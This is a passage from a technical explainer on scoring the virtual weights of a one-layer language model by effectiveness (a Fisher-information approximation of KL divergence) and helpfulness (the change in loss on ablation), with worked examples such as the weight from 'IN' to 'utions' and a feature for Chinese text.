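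The other features may still be useful. The transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases far more often than the MLPs had neurons for them. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, so their result may not hold for a small MLP with plain ReLU neurons. But if it does, retraining the transcoder would change many of the weights to and from its features.

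About 37% of the virtual weights start or end at a transcoder feature, and another 57% belong to attention heads but don't connect to a feature. The remaining 6% are the Tokens→Logits weights. Anyone with the model's embeddings, position vectors and unembedding can calculate these exactly, without having to train a transcoder or decide what a head does.

The method does not carry over directly to deeper models, where features connect to later features and heads can pass on what earlier heads have moved. The number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head combinations with the cube. *Circuit Tracing* makes the connections linear by fixing the attention shares and the normalisation divisors separately for each prompt, and its global weights leave out every connection that passes through attention. Every transformer has a direct path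 from tokens to logits, but in a model with normalisation, the effect of even the weights on that path would vary from text to text.

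## Measuring how much a weight changes the output

A virtual weight's size is a poor guide to its influence. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues therefore score each of the 331 million virtual weights by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities. A separate measure, helpfulness, captures whether the change makes the predictions better or worse.

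### From a divergence to a variance

Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the probabilities after ablating one weight. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the weight contributes $a_i$ to logit $i$, so that ablating it lowers that logit by $a_i$. The softmax then gives $q_i = p_i e^{-a_i} / \sum_k p_k e^{-a_k}$. Substituting this into the definition gives an exact expression, in which $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over tokens weighted by their probabilities:

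$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-a}\right]$$

When the contributions are small, the logarithm is approximately $-\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(a)$. The two averages cancel, and half the variance remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a) = \tfrac12\,a^TFa, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. Effectiveness is the average of this quantity over the text:

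$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[a^TFa\right]$$

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion in *Jacobian Scopes* to find which words in a prompt influence a prediction. They explain that it has to go to second order because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes, so its slope there is also zero. A first-order estimate would therefore give every weight a score of zero.

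The variance is also zero, as it should be, when a weight raises every logit by the same amount, because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. A weight scores highly only if it raises the logits of some plausible tokens relative to others.

### Weights onto a logit

Three of the six families end at a logit: Tokens→Logits, Features→Logits and Tokens→OV→Logits. A weight $w$ in these families changes only one logit, by $sw$, where $s$ is the activity of its source. For a token or position on the direct path, $s$ is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature, $s$ is its activation, and for an attention head it is the head's total attention to the source token or position. If $p$ is the probability of the target token, the score simplifies to

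$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the target's probability is one half. It is close to zero when the other paths have already made the target nearly impossible or nearly certain.

Consider some invented weights whose source is always active with $s = 1$, and whose target always has the same probability. The last column gives the exact divergence for comparison:

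| Weight | Probability of target | Effectiveness | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000020 |
| −3 | 0.000001 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000161 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The weight of 1 has about 18,000 times the effectiveness of the weight of 3. This is how the direct weight from "IN" to "utions" can be the largest of its kind and still have little effect.

The table also shows the error from stopping at second order. Effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, so it is the same for 3 and −3. Removing the negative weight actually has about eight times the effect, because it makes the target roughly 20 times more likely, while removing the positive weight can at most eliminate the target's small probability. This error is small compared with a gap of 18,000, but it could change the order of weights with similar scores.

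### Weights onto a feature

A weight that ends at a transcoder feature affects the logits only through that feature. If the weight changes the feature's activation by $\Delta f$, and $v$ is the list of the feature's own weights to the logits, the contribution to the logits is $a = v\,\Delta f$. The score is then

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\Delta f)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)\right]$$

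The hard part is calculating $\Delta f$. A simple linear estimate, which is $sw$ when the feature is active and zero when it is not, misses the effect of a weight that keeps a feature inactive. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives −1 from one token and 1.3 from its other inputs. The total is 0.3, so the feature is off and the linear estimate is zero. Without the negative weight, the feature's activation would be 1.3.

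Turner and colleagues instead subtract the weight's contribution from the feature's total input $f_{\text{pre}}$ and pass the result through the JumpReLU again:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - sw)$$

In the example this gives $0 - 1.3 = -1.3$. The method also corrects errors for positive weights. If the same feature has a total input of 0.6 and one weight contributes 2 to it, the linear estimate is 2, but removing the weight can lower the activation by only 0.6. If the weight instead contributes 0.2, the linear estimate is 0.2, but removing the weight takes the input below the threshold and turns the feature off. The activation again changes by 0.6, three times the linear estimate.

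The researchers also tried a simpler version of the variance that takes less compute, $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)v_j^2$, which treats the logits separately. It correlated less well with helpfulness, so they kept the full variance. The simpler version can be above zero even when the probabilities don't change. For example, suppose only two tokens are plausible, each with a probability of one half, and a feature raises both logits by 1. The probabilities stay the same and the full variance is 0, but the simpler version gives 0.5.

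### Weights that direct attention

QK weights are harder to score because they act through the attention softmax. Changing one attention score changes a head's share of attention at every position. Suppose a head at the current position gives position $k$ a share $A_k = e^{x_k}/Z$, where $x_k$ is the attention score and $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. A QK weight contributes $sw$ to the score of one position, $k^*$. (This leaves out the constant by which the model scales its attention scores.)

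Removing the contribution multiplies one term of the sum by $e^{-sw}$ and leaves the others unchanged, so the new sum is

$$Z' = Z - e^{x_{k^*}}\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)$$

Dividing by $Z$ gives the ratio of the new sum to the old one:

$$r = \frac{Z'}{Z} = 1 - A_{k^*}\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)$$

The share at $k^*$ becomes $A_{k^*}e^{-sw}/r$, and every other share is divided by $r$.

In the earlier example, the text "the cat the" has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the weight from "the" to "cat" contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score of "cat", then $e^{-sw}$ is one half and $r = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. Removing the weight lowers the share of "cat" from 0.3 to about 0.18 and raises the other two shares to about 0.59 and 0.24.

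The effect on the output depends on what the head moves from each position. Let $v_k$ be the effect on the logits of giving position $k$ all of the head's attention, and $\bar v$ the average of these effects, weighted by the actual shares. Let $u_k$ and $\bar u$ be the same for the inputs to the features. Removing the weight then changes the logits by approximately

$$\frac{r-1}{r}\Big[(v_{k^*} - \bar v) + W_{FL}\big(M \odot (u_{k^*} - \bar u)\big)\Big]$$

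where $M$ is a list with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If all positions would have the same effect, the differences are zero, since it doesn't matter where the head gets its information. The effectiveness is half the average variance of this change, but the researchers make several approximations to calculate it.

The measurement treats repeated tokens as independent. The weight from "the" to "the" acts at two positions in the example. If it contributes ln 2 at each, removing it from one position at a time raises the share of "cat" by 0.10 and 0.03, which add up to 0.13. Removing it from both at once raises the share by 0.16.

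They also treat features as independent of one another and of the head's direct effect on the logits. If a change in attention activates one feature that raises a token's logit and another that lowers it, the two effects partly cancel in the model, but the score counts both.

Finally, they assume that a change in attention never turns a feature on or off. This assumption gives the same linear estimate that they rejected for weights onto features, so QK scores can miss the same kind of inhibition. QK weights make up about a third of the total. All the scores are in nats, so they are comparable across families in principle, but comparing QK weights with other weights requires more caution than comparing weights within a family.

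### Scoring every weight in one pass

Turner and colleagues use $2^{29}$ tokens (about 537 million) from the training corpus, more than five times as many as they trained the model on. Ablating the 331 million weights one at a time on this text would require running the model on about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ tokens. Instead, they compute all the scores in a single pass, without calculating gradients.

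For weights onto a logit, $w$ is outside the average in $\tfrac12 w^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2p(1-p)]$, so the program can keep a running total of $s^2p(1-p)$ for each pair of source and target as the model processes the text. At the end, it divides each total by the number of tokens and multiplies by $w^2/2$. In the exact divergence, $w$ can't be moved outside the average this way because it appears inside a logarithm.

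The scores for weights onto features don't separate either, because of the JumpReLU. But removing a weight from an inactive source changes nothing, so the program can skip it. Only one token and one position are active at a time on the direct path, so the program has to evaluate only 8,192 of the roughly 21 million Tokens→Features weights at each step. Attention requires more work, since a head spreads its attention over many earlier tokens. The researchers can also divide the text among many processors and add up the totals.

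About 315 million of the 331 million weights have an effectiveness above zero. At least 2 million of the others are the QK weights from a position to a later one. Because so few weights have no effect at all, anyone who wants to discard the ineffective ones has to choose a threshold.

Effectiveness scores are similar to expected attribution, which Olah and colleagues tested on toy models and Anthropic also uses on larger models. The main difference is that effectiveness accounts for whether a weight's influence reaches the output probabilities.

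### Earlier scores based on second derivatives

The idea of ranking weights by curvature comes from research on making networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), wanted to delete the parameters whose removal would increase the training error least, and argued that a parameter's size was a poor guide to this. They estimated the increase, which they called saliency, from the parameter's value $u$ and the second derivative $h$ of the error with respect to it:

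$$\text{saliency} = \tfrac12\,h\,u^2$$

For a virtual weight onto a logit, this is the same formula as effectiveness, with $h = \mathbb{E}[s^2p(1-p)]$. The match is exact because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the matrix $F$ whatever the correct answer is. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves this property of the second derivative.

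The two methods ignore the first derivative for different reasons. Le Cun and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero. Effectiveness avoids this assumption by comparing the ablated model with the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers. At a minimum, any small change to the parameters raises the error or leaves it the same, so by Le Cun and colleagues' estimate no parameter could be harmful. Virtual weights can still be harmful because training cannot adjust them one at a time, so changing a single one could lower the loss even at a minimum for the original parameters.

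In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had recommended measuring changes this way, and suggested the KL divergence for language models. They point out that researchers often study networks that haven't finished training, and that two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions.

*Optimal Brain Damage* also assumes that the effects of deleting several parameters add up. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predicted error stayed close to the actual error until the researchers had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the effect of each deletion increasingly depended on the others.

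Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions between parameters in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix $H$ of second derivatives, and adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate for each deletion. The saliency of parameter $q$ becomes

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

They compared the methods on a nine-weight network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed an unnecessary weight in every run, while the older methods often removed a necessary one. They also noted that if error is measured by the KL divergence, the Fisher matrix replaces $H$.

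Turner and colleagues score weights individually, as in *Optimal Brain Damage*. A full matrix for 331 million weights would have about $10^{17}$ entries. It would also suit their purpose less well, because a weight the network relies on can have a low saliency in Optimal Brain Surgeon if other weights could be adjusted to compensate for its removal. That low score is useful for shrinking a network but misleading about how the existing one works.

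Arora and colleagues' objection that weights can interact still applies to individual scores. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show how much interactions can matter in a group of eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They measured the heads' curvature on a bracket-matching task at 154 points during training. Changes in the total curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

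### The objection from singular learning theory

A more basic objection comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), changing a trained network's weights in some directions doesn't affect the loss at all, and in others affects it only at high order. Second derivatives are zero in both cases, so they can't distinguish a weight change that never affects the loss from one that does once it is large enough.

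Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, compare two loss functions of two parameters:

$$L_1 = w_1^2 + w_2^2, \qquad L_2 = w_1^2\,w_2^4$$

Both loss functions have a minimum at zero. The first is an ordinary bowl, and the area where the loss is below a small tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$. The second has second derivatives that are all zero at the minimum, and the area shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. This exponent, called the local learning coefficient, has been proposed as a measure of how tightly the data constrain a network. An older measure of flatness, the logarithm of the determinant of the second-derivative matrix, is undefined when the determinant is zero, as it is for neural networks.

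Bushnaq and colleagues give an example that is more relevant to ablation. The loss is $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is very small, say 0.01. Close to $w = 0$, the squared term dominates, so the curvature describes the loss well. But when $w$ moves from 0 to 1, the squared term gives a rise of 0.0001, while the true rise is 1.0001. Ablation removes a whole weight, so the change can be large enough for this error to matter.

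Turner and colleagues accept that effectiveness belongs to the local quadratic picture that the learning coefficient was meant to correct. They describe their score as deliberately narrower because it covers one virtual weight at a time in one finished model, and they don't claim that it recovers the geometry described in singular learning theory.

That seems a reasonable answer for weights onto a logit, which are about 37% of the total. The exact divergence is known for these weights, and its curvature is zero only if the source is never active, since the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The quadratic estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or eight or more for large weights, but it is never zero for a weight that affects the output. For weights onto features, the researchers compute the most abrupt step, the JumpReLU, exactly. The objection is stronger for QK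 weights, whose scores don't account for features switching on or off, and for removing many weights together.

Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on how far the quadratic approximation holds. When they shifted the parameters of a head or MLP at random by about 2.5% of their typical size, the curvature predicted the average divergence to within 0.04% in the median case. They also tested a much larger change, removing a whole component. For each component they calculated a score similar to effectiveness, the curvature with respect to scaling its output up or down. Over the course of training, this score and the actual divergence after removal rose and fell together, with a median rank correlation of 0.98 after allowing for general trends. A rank correlation measures agreement in ordering, not in size, and the tests covered only whole heads and MLPs on one synthetic task. However, ordering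 matters most to researchers deciding which weights to remove first.

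## Measuring whether a weight raises or lowers the loss

Turner and colleagues define a weight's helpfulness as the average rise in loss from ablating it. Helpfulness is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse, whereas effectiveness does not distinguish between the two. Helpfulness also identified the real connections in the toy models.

### An exact formula for weights onto a logit

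Suppose a weight $w$ adds $sw$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p$. The loss at one position is $\ln Z - z_t$, where $Z$ is the sum of exponentials in the softmax and $z_t$ is the logit of the token that comes next. Removing the weight multiplies $Z$ by $1 - p(1 - e^{-sw})$, by the same reasoning as for the attention shares. If $j$ is the token that comes next, removing the weight also lowers $z_t$ by $sw$, which adds $sw$ to the loss. Averaging over the text gives

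$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ comes next})\Big]$$

The formula is exact for all three families that end at a logit. On the attention path, it stays exact even when the source token occurs several times in the text, because every occurrence contributes to the same logit and $s$ is the head's total attention to all of them.

Suppose a weight has $sw = 1$ onto a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 nats when another token comes next and raises it by $1 - 0.135 = 0.865$ nats when this token does. The two effects balance if this token comes next 13.5% of the time, so the weight lowers the average loss above that rate and raises it below.

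The break-even rate is lower than 20% because without the weight, the model would give the token a probability of only 8.4%. If the token follows 15% of the time, 20% is too high, but it is a better estimate than 8.4%.

A positive weight onto a token that never follows its source must raise the loss, because the second term of the formula is always zero and the first is the logarithm of a number below one. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so we can tell that the direct weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful without any statistics. Each use of such a weight raises the loss by at most $-\ln(1-p)$, which is almost equal to $p$ when $p$ is small. If the other paths have already reduced the token's probability to one in a million, the weight adds at most about a millionth of a nat.

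By the same argument, a negative weight onto a token that never follows is always helpful, even if it arose by accident from crowding. So a helpful weight is not necessarily one the model learned because it helps. About half of the weights are helpful, but accidental weights would produce a similar share if they were negative as often as positive.

### Why a freely trained weight would not be harmful

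Turner and colleagues do not connect helpfulness to the KL divergence by an equation, but a little algebra does so. Let $q$ now be the true probability that token $j$ comes next in a given context, and let $p'$ be the model's probabilities after ablation. For a weight onto a single logit, the exact divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = sw\,p + \ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big)$$

Averaged over the text, the indicator in the helpfulness formula becomes $q$. The two expressions then differ only in that one has $sw\,q$ where the other has $sw\,p$, so

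$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[sw\,(q - p)\big]$$

The first term is the quantity that effectiveness approximates, and it is never negative. The second is positive when the weight raises a token that the model still underrates, or lowers one that it still overrates. In the example with $sw = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, the total depends on the true probability as follows:

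| True probability $q$ | KL divergence | $sw\,(q-p)$ | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | −0.200 | −0.135 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | −0.100 | −0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The second term is $-w$ times the slope of the loss with respect to $w$, which is $\mathbb{E}[s(p-q)]$. If training could adjust this one weight freely, it would continue until the slope was zero, which would make the second term zero too. Helpfulness would then equal the average divergence, and the weight could not be harmful.

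For this to hold, the model's errors only have to cancel on average over the contexts where the source is active, not in each one. Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a model with no restrictions would match the frequencies in its training text for every context separately.

The equation doesn't hold for weights that end at a feature or direct where attention goes, but a simpler argument applies. A free weight could be zero, so at its best value the loss is no higher than it would be with the weight at zero. The argument is weaker for these families because training might stop at a value that is only better than those near it. This problem doesn't arise for weights onto a logit, because the loss is a convex function of each one when everything else stays fixed.

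### Shared parameters or unfinished training

If a weight onto a logit is harmful, then training either could not set it independently or had not finished. Both are true of Anthropic's model, whose loss was still falling when training ended after 11,933 steps. The training recipe also rescales the weights to a fixed norm, which could keep some of them from reaching their best values.

Sharing is the better explanation for the large positive "utions" weight. The slope for a weight onto a token that never follows is $\mathbb{E}[sp]$, which is always positive, so every training step would push a free weight down. Stopping early could leave the weight too high, but no higher than it started. The large value must therefore come from the shared parameters or from the random starting values. The starting values were not negligible, since the training loss began at 8.93 nats, above the 8.32 of a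 uniform guess. Comparing the weight before and after training would show which source is responsible.

Unfinished training is more plausible for other harmful weights, particularly those from rare tokens. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a table in which training can set every entry directly. When token frequencies fall off slowly enough, gradient descent needs more steps to reach a given accuracy as the vocabulary grows. So a model can take a long time to correct its weights even when they share no parameters.

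The case for sharing goes back to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which proved that a model with too few dimensions for the rank of the table of true log-probabilities must give the wrong probabilities in at least one context. Izzo tested whether this limit explains the errors of the Pythia language models. He fitted a table of logits to about 84,000 contexts from their training text, keeping its rank to at most 2,560, the width of one of the models. The table came much closer to the true frequencies than even the largest trained model did, so the limit on rank alone did not explain the models' errors.

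That result has limited bearing on virtual weights. The fit gave every context its own freely chosen vector, while in Anthropic's model the embedding of "IN" is the same in every text that contains "IN". Izzo also notes that 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions the models made during training, and the low rank may not hold for a larger set.

The two causes are also hard to separate because sharing slows training. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that the best change to the table of logits usually has a rank close to the vocabulary size. But one training step can change the table only by a matrix of rank at most about twice the model's width, a limit of 512 out of a possible 4,096 for Anthropic's model. In five families of larger language models, the error signal lost 95–99% of its size at the output layer, before reaching the rest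 of the network.

They demonstrated the effect with an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. A transformer with 576 dimensions has enough capacity to predict this language almost perfectly. It learned the language with a small vocabulary, but with the largest vocabulary, 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times in the training data. An observer could easily mistake this failure for a lack of capacity.

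Two controls would help separate the causes of harmful weights in the one-layer model. The first is to train the model for longer at the same width, on new text, until the loss stops falling. Any harm that disappears was due to unfinished training. The second is to widen the residual stream to 4,096 dimensions. The direct path could then represent any table of token-to-logit weights, so harm on that path should nearly vanish if sharing dimensions is the cause.

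Smaller increases in width should have a predictable effect. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower limit on how much $\nu$ vectors of length 1 must overlap in $m$ dimensions. The largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m\,(\nu - 1)}}$$

The minimum overlap for 4,096 vectors is about 0.061 in 256 dimensions and 0.041 in 512, so doubling the width cuts its square by slightly more than half. Since effectiveness depends on the square of a weight, the effect of the stray weights should also fall by roughly half if the model packs its vectors efficiently.

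Such a result would support the sharing explanation but not prove it. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about large language models, whose loss falls with width almost as fast as a theory based on superposition predicts. They think such a match does not identify the mechanism.

Width also affects how quickly a model learns. Godey and Artzi varied only the rank of the output layer in models with about 2 billion parameters. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after 11 billion. A wider version of Anthropic's model, trained on the same 98 million tokens, would probably be less crowded and also closer to the point where its loss levels off. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to train every width to that point.

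Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, might provide a control that keeps the model's width fixed. Liu and colleagues reduced superposition in their toy models by increasing weight decay. Anthropic trained its model without weight decay. It is uncertain whether increasing it would also reduce superposition in a language model, and doing so could raise the loss in other ways.

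### Why each estimate takes a billion tokens

The formula correctly shows whether a weight helps only if the average is accurate, and the average is usually much smaller than the individual effects. In the worked example, each use of the weight either lowers the loss by 0.865 nats or raises it by 0.135. If the token follows 15% of the time, the weight lowers the loss by only about 0.015 nats on average. If the uses are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval would need about 2,200 of them to exclude zero.

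Weaker weights need far more data. For example, a weight with $sw = 0.1$ might connect to a token that follows one time in a thousand, and that the model predicts with the same probability. The weight lowers the loss by about 0.000005 nats per use on average, but its effect varies by about 0.003 nats from one use to the next. Establishing the sign would take about 1.6 million uses, or almost 7 billion tokens of text if the source makes up one token in 4,096.

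Turner and colleagues divide the text into batches of 16,384 tokens and plot each weight's average effect per batch. These averages vary widely and are centred close to zero. Even weights with a clearly positive overall average are harmful in many batches.

For weights onto a logit, the calculation takes fairly little computation, because the model's ordinary output supplies $s$, $p$ and the next token, and the formula gives the effect of removal without running the model again. QK weights and weights onto features require recalculating everything downstream, so the researchers measured helpfulness only for selected weights. They used the whole training set for the weights in their detailed examples. To describe the model as a whole, they drew 7,765 weights at random and measured each over 1 billion tokens, about ten times as much text as the model had trained on. A separate sample of 1,111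 weights gives better coverage of the most and least effective ones.

The researchers give each estimate a 95% interval and call it significant if the interval excludes zero. If none of the 7,765 weights had any true average effect, but their effects all varied from token to token, about 390 would still look helpful or harmful by chance.

### Which effects are large enough to matter

With a billion tokens, an effect can also be real but too small to be of interest. The researchers therefore choose a range around zero, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and count a weight as practically zero if its whole confidence interval lies inside that range. They count a weight as helpful if the whole interval is above $\varepsilon$, and as harmful if the whole interval is below $-\varepsilon$. Otherwise its status is uncertain.

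To choose $\varepsilon$, Anthropic starts with how much the model has learned. The model's loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 nats lower than the 8.32 nats of a uniform guess. Dividing this improvement equally among the 331 million virtual weights gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per weight.

A weight with a confidence interval from $1 \times 10^{-9}$ to $3 \times 10^{-9}$ is significantly helpful, but by this standard it is practically zero. A weight with an interval from $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ is helpful by the same standard, but becomes uncertain if $\varepsilon$ is $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, which is the 4.94 nats divided among the QK weights alone. The researchers also try much stricter thresholds, up to one ten-thousandth of the total, or about 0.0005 nats for a single weight.

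Anthropic's researchers call the equal division naive, and the effects of removing single weights need not add up to 4.94 nats. The sample suggests that the figure is at least the right order of magnitude. The helpful weights sum to $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ nats and the harmful ones to $-1.12 \times 10^{-5}$, which averages about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ per weight, or about 5.7 nats over the whole model. This estimate is rough because a few large values contribute much of the sum. A total above 4.94 would not be surprising, because some benefits are counted more than once. For example, if a prediction needs both a QK weight to direct attention and another weight to carry the information, removing either one loses the same benefit.

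### Harmful alone, useful together

A weight's helpfulness describes the effect of removing that weight alone, so removing every harmful weight might not improve the model. Suppose two sources are always active together, and the weight from each adds 1 to the same token's logit. The model gives the token a probability of 0.2, but the token follows only 12% of the time. Removing either weight alone lowers the loss by 0.015 nats, so both are harmful. Removing both reduces the token's probability to about 3%, which is too low, and raises the loss by 0.050 nats, so the loss is lowest when only one is removed.

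Measuring every combination of weights is impossible. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of $n$ interacting components would require running the model once for every subset, or $2^n$ times. Researchers can instead remove a chosen group of weights and measure the loss directly, but this tests only that group.

The choice of text matters most for rare events. A weight of 3 onto a token with a probability of one in a million would be helpful if the token followed its source more than about once in 3 million times. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to see the source more than 9 million times without the token following it, but the model's entire training set has only 98 million tokens. So a weight onto a token that never follows its source is certainly harmful on the text the researchers used, but could be slightly helpful on a larger collection.

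Identifying a harmful weight is not enough to repair the original model, because no edit to the original parameters ablates only one virtual weight. To remove only the "utions" weight, an engineer would have to add a separate rule that lowers the logit of "utions" by a fixed amount whenever the current token is "IN".

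## Reading four parts of the model with the two measures

The simplest way to find out what a token or feature does is to sort its virtual weights by size and look at the largest. Turner and colleagues do this for one token and three features of their one-layer model, then sort the same weights by effectiveness and helpfulness. The largest weights are misleading in three of the four cases.

### The token "IN"

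When the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, its three paths give their highest scores to "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", yet "E" has the highest total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each path gives 5 to its own top token, −1 to the other two paths' top tokens and 3 to "E". Each of the three top tokens then totals 3, while "E" totals 9. So a single path's top token may be irrelevant to the model's answer.

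The direct path is the easiest to break down because each candidate's score from it is the sum of two weights, one from the current token and one from that token's position. The largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions". But "Mrs" gets a higher total from the path, so the weight from the position must be larger for "Mrs" than for "utions".

The two measures show that the model has not learned to continue "IN" with "utions" in some unfamiliar context, as the weight's size might suggest. The weight is harmful, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Since it is also the largest weight from "IN", the other paths must have made "utions" so implausible that the average of $p(1-p)$ in the effectiveness formula is lower by a factor of roughly a thousand or more.

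Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and "T" is more likely than "E" to follow "IN". The other weights near the top also lead to upper-case continuations that make pronounceable words, which fits the capitalised text where "IN" tends to occur. Sorting by helpfulness puts much the same weights at the top. A reader can also keep the original order and discard weights below a threshold of effectiveness or helpfulness. With the thresholds Turner and colleagues chose, either filter removes the stray tokens and leaves upper-case continuations.

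The choice of threshold matters. The weights from "IN" roughly follow a normal distribution, and the median weight is about a third the size of the largest. Effectiveness is roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a normal distribution. It varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median one ten-thousandth of the maximum. A threefold difference in weight produces only a ninefold difference in effectiveness, so most of this spread must come from how plausible the targets are.

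These figures also imply that the weight to "utions", at about a thousandth of the top values, is roughly ten times as effective as the median weight from "IN". Discarding the less effective half of the weights would therefore leave "utions" at the top of the list. The distribution of effectiveness has no gap to suggest a natural cut-off.

Turner and colleagues also plot the size and effectiveness of all the weights from "IN" against their helpfulness. Size is only weakly related to helpfulness. Effectiveness is related to it much more clearly. As effectiveness increases, the weights divide into a helpful branch and a harmful branch, and the helpful branch extends further.

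That the sorted list looks sensible is weaker evidence than it seems. Effectiveness includes the probability that the whole model gives to the target, so sorting by it would tend to put common continuations near the top even if the weights from "IN" were random. Helpfulness is a better check because it depends on which token actually came next. A simple control would be to shuffle the weights among their targets, keep the probabilities fixed, and see how much less sensible the sorted list becomes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies missing baselines of this sort as a general weakness of interpretability research.

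### A feature for Chinese text

For one feature that responds to Chinese, weight size alone is a good guide. Its largest weights go to "。", the East Asian full stop, and to fragments such as "\xe5\xae" and "\xe4\xbb". Some training documents labelled as English or code evidently contained Chinese.

These fragments are pieces of Chinese characters. The usual encoding, UTF-8, stores a common Chinese character as three bytes, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has little room for whole characters, so the model often must produce them in pieces. For example, "\xe4\xbb" is the first two bytes of 他 ("he") and of 63 other characters. The feature's strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as "European" and "fran".

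The large weights are also quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness changes little. The top tokens after sorting are "\xe5", "\xe6" and "\xe7", each the first byte of many Chinese characters. They probably rise because they are plausible more often, since "\xe5" can begin 4,096 characters, compared with only 64 for "\xe5\xae".

The Hebrew feature in Anthropic's earlier one-layer model shows the same pattern. Both features respond to a script with its own small set of tokens, which are likely in that script and very unlikely elsewhere. The model can therefore give these tokens weights well above the interference. Many researchers already rely on such cases when they use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector inside a network by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes.

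### A feature for French word endings

Feature 3013 responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, so interference is a better explanation than, for example, documents that mix French and Arabic.

Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list. Most of the weights at the very top are helpful, but the most harmful ones are still mixed in with helpful ones throughout the high-effectiveness range.

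Effectiveness cannot separate them because it ignores which token came next. The Arabic tokens rank low because they are hardly ever plausible after a French word. A harmful weight that ranks high must affect a plausible next token and push its probability in the wrong direction on average.

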